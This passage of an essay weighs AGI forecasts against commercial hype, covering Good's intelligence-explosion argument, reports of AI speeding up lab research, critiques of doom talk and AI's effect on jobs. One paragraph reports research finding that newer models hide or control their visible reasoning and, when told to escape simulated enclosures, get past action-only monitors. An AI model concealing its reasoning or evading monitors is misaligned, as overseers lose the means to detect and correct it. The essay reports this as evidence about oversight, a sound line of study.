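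There is plenty of evidence that AGI talk is useful to companies. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers saw claims of imminent AGI as marketing spin. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AI's supposed power to transform society as central to companies' pitch for investment, and *Deep Hype* notes that OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $300 billion explicitly to fund AGI research. But a profitable forecast can still be right. EMC, which sold data storage, paid for studies that correctly predicted a huge increase in data. A commercial motive is a reason to discount an executive's unsupported word, but not to discount a proof that anyone can check by computer.

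### Good's argument and existential risk

The classic argument that AI progress could run out of control comes from the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, whose forecasts Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 he wrote that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The better machine can design a better one still, and so on. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now call a superintelligence.

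In 1959 Good also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, so between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the intelligence explosion, and in 1970 he put the ultraintelligent machine at about 1994, give or take ten years. All three predictions were wrong, and their central estimates were 16 to 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common.

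These failures are not evidence against the argument, which is only that an explosion will follow if people build such a machine. Nobody had built one by 1978, so nobody could have tested the argument by then. The missed dates do not support it either. Good's claim needs evidence of its own if it is to be more than a warning that nothing can refute.

His "clearly" is too strong. Suppose each redesign brings the same gain, the first takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years however many redesigns there are, so progress would explode. If every redesign takes two years, progress continues at a steady pace, and if each takes longer than the last, progress slows down. The argument therefore depends on whether better machines speed up AI research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

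Evidence on this from 2026 is mixed. METR studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

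Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different periods or measures, and they leave it unclear whether Good's loop has begun at Google.

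Even if an intelligence explosion happened, it need not be a catastrophe. Good expected machines to solve the hardest problems of science and free people from the need to work. The argument for existential risk also has to assume that the machines might act against human interests and that people might be unable to notice or stop them.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports evidence on the second of these conditions. Many developers watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The institute found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The models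 were following instructions, so this is not evidence that they want to escape, but one of the main ways of catching a model that did want to is becoming less reliable.

Sceptics reply that talk of catastrophe is itself hype. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times coverage between November 2022 and August 2024. He treats apocalyptic warnings and promises of near-religious salvation as building blocks of chatbot hype, because both make the product seem momentous. An essay in Noema, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Its author complains that debates about extinction distract from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers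 under algorithmic surveillance.

Bareis borrows a sharper objection from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who warned of an "if and then" syndrome. People begin with "if such a machine existed", work out the consequences, and then treat them as about to happen. This is a fair criticism of anyone who goes straight from Good's conditional argument to claiming an emergency, and Good's own dates show how easily this happens.

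But calling a warning hype doesn't show that it is false. Bareis defines hype as involving a promise that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", so a critic has to show that a claim is implausible before calling it hype. A wish to sell chatbots also explains less about some of the influential figures Bareis lists, such as the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, than about others, such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Noema essay's complaint about attention could be entirely right even if the danger were real.

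### Jobs and the automation scares

The record of past scares looks most reassuring on employment. Isaacson (2017), in *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced*, points out that the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in the early 1800s, were wrong to fear general unemployment. The Industrial Revolution made the country richer and increased employment, including in textiles.

Isaacson's point is about total employment, but many weavers did lose their livelihoods. According to the World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014), the new frames and looms drove tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the authorities hanged or transported more than a hundred Luddites. The Luddites were largely right about their own trade, even though they were wrong about the country's total employment. Likewise, a forecast that "AI will destroy jobs" can be true of some occupations even if it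 is false of the economy as a whole.

US figures for late 2026 do not show mass unemployment. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so AI was also creating work, though seldom for the people it displaced.

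Neither the layoff count nor the unemployment rate measures AI's effect on employment. Companies choose what to blame for a layoff, and may blame AI rather than admit poor sales, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The layoff count also leaves out people companies never hired because software did the work. The unemployment rate includes people who are out of work for any reason and looking for a job, but leaves out those who have stopped looking. To find AI's effect, economists would have to estimate what employment would have been without it.

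The figures are also a poor guide to AGI. Weavers' children could move to jobs that machines could not do, but AGI would by definition leave few intellectual jobs of that kind. Low unemployment in 2026 shows that AI systems have not yet put most people out of work, which is compatible with almost any forecast about a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work.
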